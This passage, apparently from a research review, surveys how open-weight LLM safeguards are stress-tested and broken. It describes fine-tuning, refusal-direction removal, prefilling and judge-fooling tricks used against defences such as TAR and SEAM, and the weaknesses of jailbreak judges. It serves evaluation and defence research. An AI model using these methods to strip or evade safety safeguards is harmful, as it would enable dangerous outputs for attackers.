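Che and colleagues were mainly interested in the opposite inference, using tampering attacks to predict how vulnerable a model is to prompt attacks that nobody has found yet. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of the two harmful fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of the five input attacks.

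As a harder test, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) provided a private prompt attack known only to the authors affiliated with the institute. Fine-tuning matched or beat this attack on 60 of the 65 models. Correlations were weaker than before, but the results of pruning and harmless fine-tuning still correlated with those of the private attack.

These results make fine-tuning a sensible stress test for models that will stay hosted. But someone who has only a prompt-based score still can't tell how much better fine-tuning would do. Fine-tuning nearly always does at least as well as the best prompt, but the gap in accuracy in the table above runs from 7 percentage points for TAR to 40 for GradDiff.

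Che and colleagues also tried to predict the success of the strongest input attack from the results of a few other attacks. With four predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual success was 0.77 (about 59% of the variation explained) when all four were input attacks, and 0.83 (about 69%) when the four could include tampering attacks. They held out all the models from one unlearning method at a time, to simulate a developer releasing a model trained in an unfamiliar way.

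Part of the improvement may come from having more combinations to choose from, since Che and colleagues report the best combination in each case. When one of the six input attacks (including UK AISI's) is held out, there are five ways to pick four of the remaining input attacks, but 330 ways to pick four of all 11 remaining attacks. The best of 330 will tend to look better than the best of five even if the tampering results add no information. Che and colleagues argue that their comparison errs in the other direction and understates the improvement, because their two strongest input attacks closely resemble each other and a truly new attack might not resemble either. Tampering results did not consistently improve predictions of the average input attack.

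The effective sample is also smaller than 65 models, because 64 of them come from eight training runs and neighbouring checkpoints from one run are likely to behave alike. Che and colleagues acknowledge that the data points are not independent and do not use their p-values for formal tests. Every model derives from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so the exact correlations may not hold for other models. The findings also did not carry over well to UK AISI's own biology evaluation. After Che and colleagues accounted for its ordinary correlation with WMDP-Bio, most tampering attacks on WMDP-Bio only weakly predicted results on the UK AISI evaluation.

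### Models trained to refuse

Most safety training aims at refusal rather than unlearning. Che and colleagues repeated the experiment with nine existing versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one uncensored version that complied with anything. Fine-tuning did better than the best of the five input attacks on every model except the uncensored one, which had little resistance to remove. They found no reliable correlation between the success rates of tampering and input attacks, though with nine models they could have detected only a very strong relationship.

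They also tried Cascade, a private multi-turn attack from the company Haize Labs. Its success correlated with that of the tampering attacks, but those attacks generally did not beat it. The measured scores again came out in the unexpected order, so a short fine-tuning run can't be assumed to set an upper limit on what prompts can do.

TamperBench covers more model families and suggests a simpler reason why earlier scores may fail to predict the outcome for refusals. Hossain and colleagues measured StrongREJECT scores before and after tampering. The two versions of Mistral-7B started far apart, at 0.31 for the base model and 0.64 for the assistant, partly because the base model followed instructions poorly. After the worst attack, both scored between 0.86 and 0.90, as did the other undefended models of about their size. These final scores vary so little that knowing a model's earlier score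 would barely improve a prediction.

That comparison does not directly test whether jailbreak scores predict tampering scores, because its starting scores come from plain requests rather than prompt attacks. But the same problem would affect any score taken before tampering. A real difference between two such models on a jailbreak benchmark can be useful to a company that hosts them and still barely matter to an attacker who fine-tunes them.

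### Cheap tests that predict expensive ones

Other researchers have studied whether quick tests, including some that need full access, can replace prompt attacks that take far more compute. Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, first built the benchmark that the quick tests would have to predict. It combines six prompt-based attacks, among them GCG and PAIR, which together try 727 prompts for each harmful request. The combined attack succeeds if any prompt works. They ran it on 33 mostly small open-weight models with 300 requests from AdvBench, making more than 7 million attempts.

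They then tried three faster substitutes, or proxies. The first sends the harmful request unchanged, the second prefills the answer with a compliant opening, and the third is an embedding attack. The full set of attacks takes an average of 1,731 seconds per request on an H100 graphics processor, or about 144 hours for all 300 requests. Plain requests and prefilling take about one second each, and embedding attacks take about five.

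Pearson's correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and so how well the proxy predicts the actual success rate. Rank correlations measure only whether the proxy puts the models in the right order. Across model families, plain requests gave the best ranking, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.90 for embedding attacks and 0.79 for prefilling. Kendall's coefficient, another rank measure, was 0.83 for plain requests. If there are no ties, plain requests put about 92% of model pairs in the same order as the full set of attacks.

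Plain requests, the weakest attack, rank models best, which is surprising because they usually succeed less than 5% of the time. The differences between those small rates are informative, but a tester needs enough requests to see them. If a model complies with 1% of plain requests, a tester who sends 50 has a 61% chance of seeing no harmful answer, and a tester who sends 300 has a 5% chance. Beyer and colleagues found that embedding attacks ranked models better below about 50 requests, and plain requests ranked them better above that. Embedding attacks also predicted the success rate itself better, with a Pearson correlation of 0.87.

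Because all six attacks in the expensive benchmark are prompt-based, the study does not show that any proxy predicts how models fare under fine-tuning. It does provide some evidence about milder forms of full access. If embedding attacks rank models much as prompts do, a prompt-based score is also a fair guide to how models rank under embedding attacks, because correlation is symmetric. But a score that ranks models correctly can still understate how often attacks succeed, since prefilling and embedding attacks often succeeded far more often than plain requests. The ranking under prefilling may also depend on how many openings the tester tries. Beyer and colleagues used one opening per request, whereas the later FAR.AI study tried 23 styles of opening and found that most differences between models disappeared.

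Beyer and colleagues also suggest using proxies to pick the most robust checkpoint while training a defence, and they test this on circuit breaking. This is a sensible shortcut for a hosted model. But a developer who plans to release the weights could end up choosing a checkpoint that resists prompts and can still be broken by fine-tuning, as the rerouted model was in the unlearning experiment.

More recent work predicts attack success from a small sample for many more models, but again only for prompt-based attacks. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, collected answers from 79 models through an API and placed each model on a kind of map, where models with similar answers are close together. They combined a new model's position with its results on a small sample of attacks to predict its success rate on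 all 2,622 test prompts. With 50 prompts, they could identify the most vulnerable quarter of models with a score of 0.94 out of 1, where random guessing would get about 0.25. Map positions based on harmless questions were about as useful as those based on a typical category of harmful ones.

At 50 prompts, however, the combined method gave an average weight of 84% to the plain success rate on those prompts and 16% to the map. The map mattered mainly when there were five prompts or fewer. Helm and colleagues also used a fixed list of attack texts, so their target is a weaker measure than one based on attacks that adapt to each model.

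A more basic limit for open-weight models is that Helm and colleagues' method does not predict from the original model's answers how harmful a modified copy would be. They treat every change to the weights as creating a new model that needs its own evaluation. Their method could quickly score an existing modified copy.

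## Testing safeguards that are meant to survive modification

A few minutes of fine-tuning can undo ordinary safety training, so some researchers try to build safeguards that persist when an attacker changes the weights. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) call a safeguard durable if changing the weights cannot remove it, or can do so only with much more effort. One approach is to train the model against simulated attacks, so that real ones achieve little. Another is to design the model so that an attack ruins it. A developer can also keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that an attacker has less to extract.

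### TAR: training against simulated attacks

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). TAR's main version aims to keep a model from answering expert questions related to biological, chemical or cyber weapons, even after an attacker has fine-tuned the model on relevant text.

Training has two phases. The first installs an ordinary unlearning safeguard, which pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards random vectors. On its own, this safeguard lowered accuracy on the WMDP-Bio test to 27.3%, close to guessing, but fine-tuning attacks raised it back to an average of 61.6%.

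The second phase repeats three steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on hazardous text for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. At several points during this simulated attack, measure how useful the copy has become to the attacker.
3. Adjust the original weights so that the attack would have achieved less, while preserving the model's performance on harmless text.

As a formula, TAR looks for the weights θ that minimise

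λ₁ × [average of T(a(θ)) over the simulated attacks a] + λ₂ × R(θ)

Here a(θ) is the model after attack a. R is the loss on harmless text, plus a penalty if the model's activations drift from their original values. T is the tamper-resistance loss, which is lower when the attacked model is less useful to the attacker. λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between R and T. TAR computes the gradient of T at the attacked weights and applies it to the original weights, because working out exactly how each original weight affects the result of 64 training steps would be impractical.

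The choice of T matters a great deal. Earlier work maximised the attacker's loss, but Tamirisa and colleagues found that this made the loss rise sharply in the first few steps of an attack and then fall again. They maximise entropy instead, so that the attacked model spreads its predictions on hazardous text as evenly as possible over all tokens. This kept the attacker's loss high throughout the simulated attack. In a second version of TAR, which protects refusals, T is lower when the attacked model prefers a refusal to a harmful answer.

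In the first version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps and reported tests with 28 attacks, as Qi and colleagues recount. The revised version claims resistance to hundreds of steps and uses 26 attacks, which run for 500 steps by default. All of them are forms of fine-tuning. After these attacks, Llama-3-8B-Instruct with TAR averaged 35.2% on WMDP-Bio, compared with 61.3% for the best of the other defences and 70.5% for the undefended model. Refusals held up much less well. After fine-tuning, jailbreaks from HarmBench still succeeded 63.9% of the time against TAR, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. (Elsewhere in the paper, the figure for TAR is 61.7%.)

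TAR also lowered accuracy on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points across the three weapons domains. Legitimate fine-tuning still worked in one test, where training the biology-protected model on economics raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7% and its WMDP-Bio score by only 2 points.

TAR's protection depends on which attacks its designers simulate. One attack trained the model first on harmless text and then on biology, which brought accuracy back to 58.7%. When Tamirisa and colleagues added a short version of this attack to TAR's training, accuracy after the full attack was only 29.7%. They present this as evidence that developers can patch vulnerabilities as they find them, though developers of open-weight models can do so only before release.

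### SEAM: making the attack ruin the model

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, try to make harmful fine-tuning backfire. Let g_h be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers, and g_b the gradient of the loss on ordinary helpful ones. Each step of an attack with learning rate η moves the weights by −η × g_h. To a first approximation, the loss on ordinary answers then changes by

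−η × (g_h · g_b)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive, so the attacker's step lowers the ordinary loss and the model stays capable. If they point in opposing directions, the loss rises. For example, with g_h = (1, 0), g_b = (−0.6, 0.8) and η = 0.1, it rises by 0.06.

Wang and colleagues' method, SEAM, trains the model so that the gradients oppose each other. With H(θ) as the loss on harmful answers and S(θ) as the loss on refusals, SEAM minimises

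−log H(θ) + α × S(θ) + β × cos(g_h, g_b)

The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The first term makes harmful answers less likely, so that an attacker needs more steps and does more damage along the way. The second term keeps the model refusing. Minimising the cosine exactly would require second derivatives for billions of weights, so SEAM estimates what it needs from gradients at slightly shifted weights.

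The main tests used Llama-2-7B and BeaverTails, a large set of harmful questions and answers. Wang and colleagues varied the learning rate, the amount of harmful data and the optimisation algorithm, and used both full fine-tuning and LoRA. They counted the model as compromised only if its harmfulness score exceeded 10% while its average on four general tests stayed above 30%. By that standard, none of these attacks succeeded. The model still refused after weak attacks, and the strongest lowered its average on the general tests from about 51% to below 30%. Before any attack, SEAM reduced general ability by less than a percentage point.

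Another of their tests had a less clear result. They trained SEAM on half of the BeaverTails categories and attacked it with the other half. The stronger attacks destroyed the model as intended, but the weakest left it with a harmfulness score of 11.7% and general ability at 49.7%, which narrowly meets their own definition of a compromised model. SEAM still helped, since the undefended model scored 27.1% for harmfulness under the same attack.

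SEAM's success depends on the utility constraint, because the defence is meant to make the model useless when harmful output rises, which it does not always prevent. This offers less protection against harms that require little ability. A model may also start complying with harmful requests before it loses much ability, and an attacker would stop fine-tuning at that point. The testing framework *TamperTest* should reveal such a stage, because it measures safety and ability throughout fine-tuning instead of only before and after.

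### Small changes that overturned the claims

Qi and colleagues retested TAR and RepNoise, an older defence based on random noise. RepNoise's designers had reported that their model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on as many as 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues attacked the published models only with fine-tuning, which both defences were said to withstand, and changed only details of the test.

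| Change to the test | RepNoise | TAR |
|---|---|---|
| Run the same attack five times, with the training data in a different order each time | At two of three learning rates, the most successful run did about as well as against the undefended model | The most successful run of each of three attacks raised WMDP-Bio accuracy above 60%; the original paper reported no recovery for two of them and about 45% for the third |
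| Use a standard training program instead of the designers' own | As vulnerable as the undefended model | Attacks generally more consistent and successful |
| Change how the learning rate varies during the attack | – | An attack that had sometimes failed now succeeded consistently |
| Put the test questions in the model's chat format | – | The first published model scored over 45% instead of about 25%, without any tampering |
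| Fine-tune on harmless data only | 100 examples restored much of the model's willingness to answer harmful questions | Training on text that TAR was supposed to preserve restored most of the lost accuracy |

The first row is the most damaging because it involves no new attack. The original code for RepNoise did not shuffle the training data, so every run gave the same result. An attacker can shuffle the data, run the attack several times, and keep the best copy of the model.

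Qi and colleagues examined training runs in which attacks on TAR had failed. The gradients became extremely large in the first few steps, which probably caused sudden weight changes that broke the model. When they designed an attack that kept these steps stable, the attacker's loss fell smoothly. TAR had stopped attackers who used unsuitable settings, but not one who knew how the defence worked. Testers therefore have to adapt their attacks to the defence, because a fixed list of attacks can miss a weakness that is obvious from the training curves.

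Tamirisa and colleagues first reported their results as an average over 28 attacks, which also hid failures. Twenty of the attacks applied the same kind of fine-tuning to the same biology dataset with different settings. The team had found that LoRA fine-tuning broke the defence, but only two of the 28 attacks used it. If two attacks raise accuracy to 65% and the other 26 leave it at 27%, the average is about 30%, which looks like a success even though an attacker would use one of the two that work.

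TAR's side effects were larger than the original tests had suggested. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the updated TAR model scored 4.8%, compared with 74.4% for the original. It often wrote nonsense in answer to harmless biology questions, even one as basic as what microbiology is. It also complied with more harmful requests on other subjects, and its compliance rate on one benchmark rose from 4.3% to 18.8%. A tester who checks only whether dangerous knowledge has gone could mistake a broken model for a safe one. Tests of general ability need to include subjects close to the dangerous one, where damage is most likely, and tasks that require the model to write instead of choosing from listed answers.

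Tamirisa and colleagues accepted much of this. They found that the supposedly harmless part of their training data contained a lot of hazardous biology, which explained the result with the chat format, and they retrained the model without it. They also found that a fault in the training software had overridden their random seeds, so their tests had reused data orders from TAR's training. After they corrected the fault, TAR's resistance was steady for 500 steps but varied from run to run at 1,000.

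That fault is a good reason to let outsiders attack a defence. TAR's designers tested it extensively and in good faith, but with the same faulty software they had used to build it. Casper and colleagues describe a similar gap more generally, in which papers claim resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps but outside testers find that it lasts for several hundred. O'Brien and colleagues also write that attackers can consistently undo existing techniques within several hundred steps or fewer. TAR's revised claim roughly agrees with the outsiders' figure and is consistent with the unlearning experiment by Che and colleagues, in which attacks of at most 50 steps recovered little of what TAR had suppressed.

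### Attacks that skip the training

Qi and colleagues tested only fine-tuning attacks because the defences' developers claimed resistance to nothing else. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav went beyond fine-tuning and tried refusal-direction removal and prefilling against TAR and SEAM.

The refusal-direction removal attack compared the model's activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, then edited one layer at a time at three strengths. This gives 96 edited copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A request counted as a success if any copy gave a harmful answer. The table shows the share of requests that got harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before and after this attack.

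| Version of the model | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 13% → 85% | 5% → 97% | 7% → 97% |
| SEAM | 2% → 73% | 0% → 96% | 1% → 93% |
| TAR | 5% → 26% | 4% → 62% or 68% | 29% → 33% or 77% |

Two cells for TAR contain two figures because Kuo and colleagues report different results for the same full search, a discrepancy they had not corrected by early October 2026. The lower figures come from their main results, and the higher ones from their experiment on attack budgets. In that experiment, five randomly chosen copies already succeeded on 52% of HarmBench requests. A search over all 96 copies cannot do worse than five of them, so the 33% in the main results is probably the mistake.

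Their summary also needs some correction. They write that the attacks raised success rates from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, but TAR complied with 29% of HarmBench requests before any attack. The abstract of the conference version, *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, gives the top of the range as 97%, but in the full results that is a score for the undefended model. In another test, with a different judge, TAR's score on BeaverTails after refusal-direction removal was 83% instead of 26%, so it is unclear how well TAR resists this attack. The evidence against SEAM is much stronger, because every version of the result for the 8-billion-parameter model shows it failing.

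SEAM is designed so that gradient steps towards harmful answers damage the model. It fails here because refusal-direction removal takes no such steps, so the self-destruction never starts. When Kuo and colleagues applied a single edit to the SEAM model, its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 63.0% to 61.5%.

Counting a success if any of 96 edited copies complies overstates how often a single shared copy would comply. But an attacker does not need all 96. Kuo and colleagues picked the ten most effective edits using a separate set of requests, and those ten achieved 85% of the full success rate on average. A single edit chosen the same way got the SEAM model to comply with 58% of BeaverTails requests and 84% of AdvBench requests, but only 8% of HarmBench requests.

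Prefilling was much weaker. On the 8-billion-parameter models, it raised success rates by at most 9 percentage points, and on HarmBench it slightly lowered the success rate against TAR. But Kuo and colleagues used the same generic opening for every request, and the FAR.AI study found that generic openings work far less well than ones that name the request. Their result therefore probably understates what a better prefill could do against these models.

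Another reason for caution is that Kuo and colleagues trained their own versions of TAR and SEAM, and their version of TAR simulated attacks of only 4 to 16 steps, compared with 64 in the original. Tamirisa and colleagues had found that longer simulated attacks give more resistance to fine-tuning. The shorter simulations may matter less for refusal-direction removal, which TAR does not simulate.

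Fine-tuning results for SEAM also differed sharply between studies. In Wang and colleagues' own test with mixed data, the harmfulness score stayed below 10% even when a fifth of the attacker's training examples were harmful. Kuo and colleagues used data that was one-tenth harmful and got a success rate of 73.4%, barely below the 76.6% for the undefended model. Their test was not an exact replication, because they used a newer Llama model, trained SEAM on different data and scored the answers differently. But a developer protecting a new model would also have to change the model and the data, so a defence that works only in its original setting would be of little use.

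Any test of a downloadable model should include attacks that require few resources, even when the model's designers claim only that it resists fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* likewise argues that resistance to harmful fine-tuning is only part of tamper resistance.

### A defence against refusal-direction removal

Kuo and colleagues also propose a partial remedy, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). It uses TAR's basic idea but simulates a different attack. During training, ART removes the refusal direction from each layer in turn and picks the edit that makes harmful answers most likely. It then changes the original weights to make those answers less likely after the same edit, and trains the unedited model to keep refusing.

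On Gemma-3-1B, ART reduced the success rate of refusal-direction removal from 93% to 49%. Adding ART to an existing defence reduced the rate by less, from 80% to 64% for SEAM and from 76% to 55% for TAR. The larger Llama model, defended with both TAR and ART, still gave harmful answers to 67% of requests after refusal-direction removal and 43% after fine-tuning. ART alone gave no protection against fine-tuning. It also made the otherwise undefended Gemma model refuse 11% of harmless requests, up from none.

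These gains are modest, and they come from tests against the same attack that ART simulates. An attacker who knew about ART could try something slightly different, such as editing several layers at once. Like TAR when it first appeared, ART has encouraging results from its designers but no outside attempts to break it.

### Whether raising the cost is enough

Defenders can argue that a safeguard is worth having even if it can be broken, and Qi and colleagues accept this, though they broke both defences they tested. They compare a durable safeguard to a household safe with a TL-15 rating, which certifies that the safe can withstand 15 minutes of attack by an expert with a limited set of common tools. A developer could make a similarly limited claim about a model if it specified the attacker's tools and time.

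Fifteen minutes of resistance is useful if an alarm has gone off and someone is on the way, but a person attacking a downloaded model works in private and can take as long as they want. Once one person shares a modified copy, others can use it without repeating the extra work. Tamirisa and colleagues concede that attackers can eventually get round tamper resistance and that a model stays vulnerable once they have. They treat tamper resistance as a supplement to other measures.

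Even so, making a safeguard harder to remove has some value. It could deter casual attackers until someone releases a modified copy, and it could delay that release. A safeguard that fails against a determined attacker may also protect the many users who fine-tune a model for ordinary purposes and do not want to weaken its refusals. Qi and colleagues count this as real progress, provided the designers make clear that this is what they claim. Tamirisa and colleagues add that developers have a legal duty to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and may fail in that duty if their safeguards are easy to remove.

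Tests can measure how much a defence adds to the cost of an attack. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on a model of about 7 billion parameters cost roughly $200. On that estimate, getting past a defence that holds for 500 steps costs the attacker about $10 in computing time. The skilled labour needed to find a working attack may cost far more, but only until somebody publishes a program that automates the work.

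### Keeping the knowledge out

TAR and SEAM both start from a model that has already learned dangerous knowledge. Qi and colleagues suggest a simple way to test whether a defence has removed this knowledge, by training the model on text that doesn't contain it. If the knowledge comes back, the defence had not removed it. Both RepNoise and TAR failed this test.

O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent the model from learning the material in the first place. They filtered the pretraining data in two stages:

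1. A program searches every document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from about 24,000 documents related to hazardous biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the training data. This settles about 92% of documents at very little cost.
2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and estimates how likely each one is to contain hazardous material. It removes those above a set threshold and keeps the rest, such as ordinary biology texts that happen to use the same words.

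The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power that went into training the model. O'Brien and colleagues also tried a stricter filter that skips the second stage and removes everything the blocklist catches, which was 8.4% of the main pretraining documents. Then they trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and one on unfiltered data.

O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models had little of the targeted knowledge and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. The models resisted fine-tuning on biothreat-related text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the defences they applied after pretraining. Those defences included circuit breaking, alone and combined with training against simulated changes to the activations. They did not test TAR, which they considered too expensive and delicate.

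Prefilling and refusal-direction removal cannot supply facts that were filtered out of the training data, so the attacker has to teach them to the model. The computing time for 10,000 training steps may be cheap, but the attacker also has to collect hundreds of millions of tokens of suitable text, and a person with no background in biology may not know what to look for. Filtering is therefore a different kind of obstacle from a safeguard that fails once somebody finds the right settings.

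An attacker can also supply the missing knowledge without retraining the model. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models can still use dangerous information when it appears in the prompt, for instance after a search tool retrieves it. Adding circuit breaking gave some protection against this, but an attack that combined fine-tuning with retrieval got past every defence they tested, including filtering and circuit breaking together. A test of a filtered model therefore needs to include a version with access to documents, since many people would use the model with a search tool anyway.

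Filtering makes the most sense where harm depends on specialised knowledge that few ordinary users need. Writing abusive messages takes no such knowledge, and much of what a model needs for a cyberattack is ordinary programming skill. This may be why removing cybersecurity data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training had only a modest effect.

The filtered models were also small and not very capable. O'Brien and colleagues trained only until the unfiltered model answered 50% of WMDP-Bio questions correctly, and they did not turn any of them into full chat assistants. A much larger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from the ordinary biology left in its data, or relearn it from fewer examples. According to the forum post, nobody has rigorously studied how the number of steps needed to break a safeguard changes with model size.

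## How harmful outputs are counted and where the count goes wrong

A published figure, such as the 73% success rate of refusal-direction removal against SEAM, can be wrong because of the prompts chosen, the attack set-up or the judge. Some of these errors get worse when the attacker has the weights.

### How many prompts

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examine each step of the testing process. They point out that the usual jailbreak datasets contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and that researchers often use just 40 or 50 of them, sometimes without explaining how they chose them.

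If an attack succeeds on a share p of n prompts, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

A 95% confidence interval is the range of underlying success rates, on similar prompts, that fit the result reasonably well. For 75 successes in 150 prompts, it runs from about 42% to 58%.

Comparisons between models are even less certain. Suppose an attack succeeds on 10 of 100 prompts against one model and 18 of 100 against another. The second rate is almost twice the first, but the difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The combined success rate is 14%, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.14 × 0.86 × 2/100), or about 0.049. The observed difference of 0.08 is therefore 1.63 standard errors. If the two models were equally robust, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 10% of the time (p ≈ 0.10). A tester would need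 about 290 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size.

That calculation assumes that each model received a separate sample of prompts, but testers usually send both models the same ones. If all 10 prompts that worked on the first model also worked on the second, the models differ on only eight prompts, all of which worked only on the second. Chance alone would produce a split that one-sided less than 1% of the time. If no prompt worked on both models, the difference is far from significant. The totals are 10 and 18 in both cases, so testers should publish the result for each prompt.

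Small samples can reveal large effects, as Beyer and colleagues acknowledge. A few dozen prompts would have been enough to show that prefilling defeats Kimi K3.1 Pro's refusals. Sample size matters more for measuring the modest gains that many defences offer and for testing claims that an attack never works. An attack that fails on all 100 prompts in a test could still have a true success rate of up to about 3%.

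An interval calculated over prompts also leaves out variation between training runs. Qi and colleagues broke RepNoise partly by repeating the same fine-tuning attack with the data in a different order, a weakness that testing more prompts would not have revealed.

Searching over many attack settings and reporting the highest score tends to overstate how often a model complies. Suppose a tester makes 40 modified copies of a model, each of which truly complies with 80% of requests, and tests each copy on 100 requests. If the measurement errors are independent, the highest of the 40 scores will be nearly 9 percentage points too high on average. The tester can correct this by testing the highest-scoring copy again on new requests.

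### How much the set-up matters

Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the first 100 HarmBench prompts, changing one detail of the set-up at a time. They counted an attack as successful if any prompt found during the search worked.

| Set-up | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Reference: Meta's chat format, strict token filter, 16-bit weights | 77% |
| Default chat format from the Hugging Face software | 85% |
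| Token filter from a widely used GCG program | 78% |
| Suffix may include characters outside the basic English set | 73% |
| Weights compressed to 8 bits | 71% |
| No system prompt | 47% |

A careful researcher might make any of these choices. Among the five set-ups that kept a system prompt, the success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Some of that range is probably chance, since the results from five independent samples of 100 prompts would typically span about 10 points even if the set-up made no difference. Using the same prompts each time removes some of this noise, but GCG's random search still adds some. The drop to 47% is too large to explain by chance.

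A mistake in the set-up can also be very hard to notice. Llama 2 begins each answer with a whitespace token that does not show up in the printed text. When Beyer and colleagues included this token in GCG's target, the attack succeeded on 91% of prompts after 250 steps. When they left it out, part of the search went into making the model skip the token, and the attack succeeded on only 63%. A researcher who made this mistake would get a plausible result and conclude that the model was fairly robust.

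The target opening can cause a similar problem. Nearly all the targets supplied with HarmBench use the same stock phrase. Some models rarely begin an answer that way, which makes them look harder to attack than they are. Beyer and colleagues found that several models with added safety training gave the phrase an extremely low probability even in reply to a harmless request, probably because their training data included similar openings. An attack that targets a different opening may still succeed against such a model.

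An attacker who has the weights can choose many of these details. They can try several chat formats, write or remove the system prompt, and run the model at whatever precision works best. The relevant figure for this attacker is therefore the highest across the set-ups, which is 85% here. The token filter excludes control tokens, which mark the boundaries between turns and which users of a chat service cannot type. This is fair when testing a hosted service, but someone running a downloaded model can insert these tokens freely, so the filter makes the test too lenient.

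### What counts as a success

The judge can affect the result even more than the set-up. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three open-weight models with 50 AdvBench requests, and scored the answers in three ways. Keyword matching counts an answer as a success if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases. A trained classifier gives each answer a risk score. The third judge, the language model Qwen3-30B, follows StrongREJECT's instructions and rates specificity s and convincingness c from 1 to 5. With r = 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, the StrongREJECT score is

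(1 − r) × (s + c − 2)/8

An answer with a specificity of 4 and a convincingness of 3 scores 0.625, above the 0.5 that Nguyen and colleagues required for a success.

One attack translated the requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and translated the answers back. Its success rate was 96.0% under keyword matching, the highest of the eight attacks, but 62.7% under the classifier and 2.7% under the Qwen3 judge, the lowest of the eight. When Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 answers their scoring model had selected for Vicuna, one of the models, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which gave no help but contained no refusal phrase.

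The ranking of attacks here depends on the judge, because the gap between judges varies from attack to attack and is not a constant difference in strictness. The classifier counted no successes for an attack based on nested fictional scenes, while the Qwen3 judge scored it at 37.3%.

Beyer and colleagues found the same problem on a much larger scale. They ran 10 attacks on 25 models and scored nearly 5.3 million answers with two common judges, HarmBench's and a small model trained for StrongREJECT. Success rates were consistently lower with the StrongREJECT judge, as expected from its stricter definition. But the gap varied, reaching 25% for some attacks and 24% for some models, and it differed even among four models derived from Mistral 7B. The study had no human labels, so it does not show which judge was more accurate.

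### Checking judges against people

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, a 2026 audit, compared automated judges' verdicts with 6,642 human-verified labels on answers from four open-weight models. On average, the judges did about as well as random guessing. HarmBench's judge agreed with people on as few as 45% of the answers that Llama-3.1-8B gave to unmodified requests, and on up to 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Accuracy varied with the attack, the model and the subject of the request, and answers from smaller models were slightly harder to judge.

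Changing the pass mark would not have solved the problem. The audit also measured how often a judge scores a randomly chosen harmful answer higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, where guessing gives 0.5. For the judge JailJudge, this figure ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 on Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the attack. Averaging several judges did not help much either, and on some requests almost all of them gave the same wrong verdict.

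To estimate how much these errors inflate success rates, the audit multiplied each reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of answers it marked harmful that people also considered harmful. In one comparison, the Best-of-N attack had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after this correction. Best-of-N tries many altered versions of a request until the judge marks an answer harmful, so the judge has many chances to mislabel a harmless one.

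*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) reached a much more favourable verdict. It compared six judging methods on two sets of human-labelled answers, 730 in all. The best method, JADES, splits each request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. JADES matched the human labels 92.3% of the time on the first set and 95.2% on the second. HarmBench's judge reached 88.3% on the first set, about twice its lowest accuracy in the other audit.

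Both studies tested HarmBench's judge, so much of the difference in their results probably comes from the answers being judged. *A Coin Flip for Safety* labelled answers that a StrongREJECT judge had already marked as successes, which left out many plain refusals. Those are the easiest answers to judge, so the audit probably understates how accurate judges are on a typical mix. But this cannot explain the whole difference, because one of Mu's two sets also leaves out refusals. Accuracy on that set can be misleading because only 73 of its 330 answers are harmful, so a judge that called every answer harmless would be 78% accurate. JailbreakBench's judging method was 85.5% accurate on the set, but only 64.7% of the answers it marked as harmful were harmful.

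Neither the near-random accuracy nor the 95% should therefore be applied to every safety test. Mu's answers came from five older models, including Vicuna 13B, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, and both sets are in English. Someone testing a new attack on a new model cannot know in advance which result theirs will resemble.

Minor changes in presentation can also make a judge less accurate. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) tested four safety judges on 100 answers, half of them harmful, and on versions that another language model had rewritten in different styles. People's verdicts barely changed, but when the answers read like stories, the share of harmful ones that HarmBench's judge missed rose from 12% to 36%. Rewriting them as bullet points slightly improved the accuracy of all four judges.

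Eiras and colleagues also tried to fool the judges by placing harmless text before and after each answer. WildGuard, the most accurate judge on the original answers, then missed every harmful one. HarmBench's judge withstood this trick but missed 94% of harmful answers when a long enough harmless passage followed them. The samples were small, but the effects are far too large to be due to chance.

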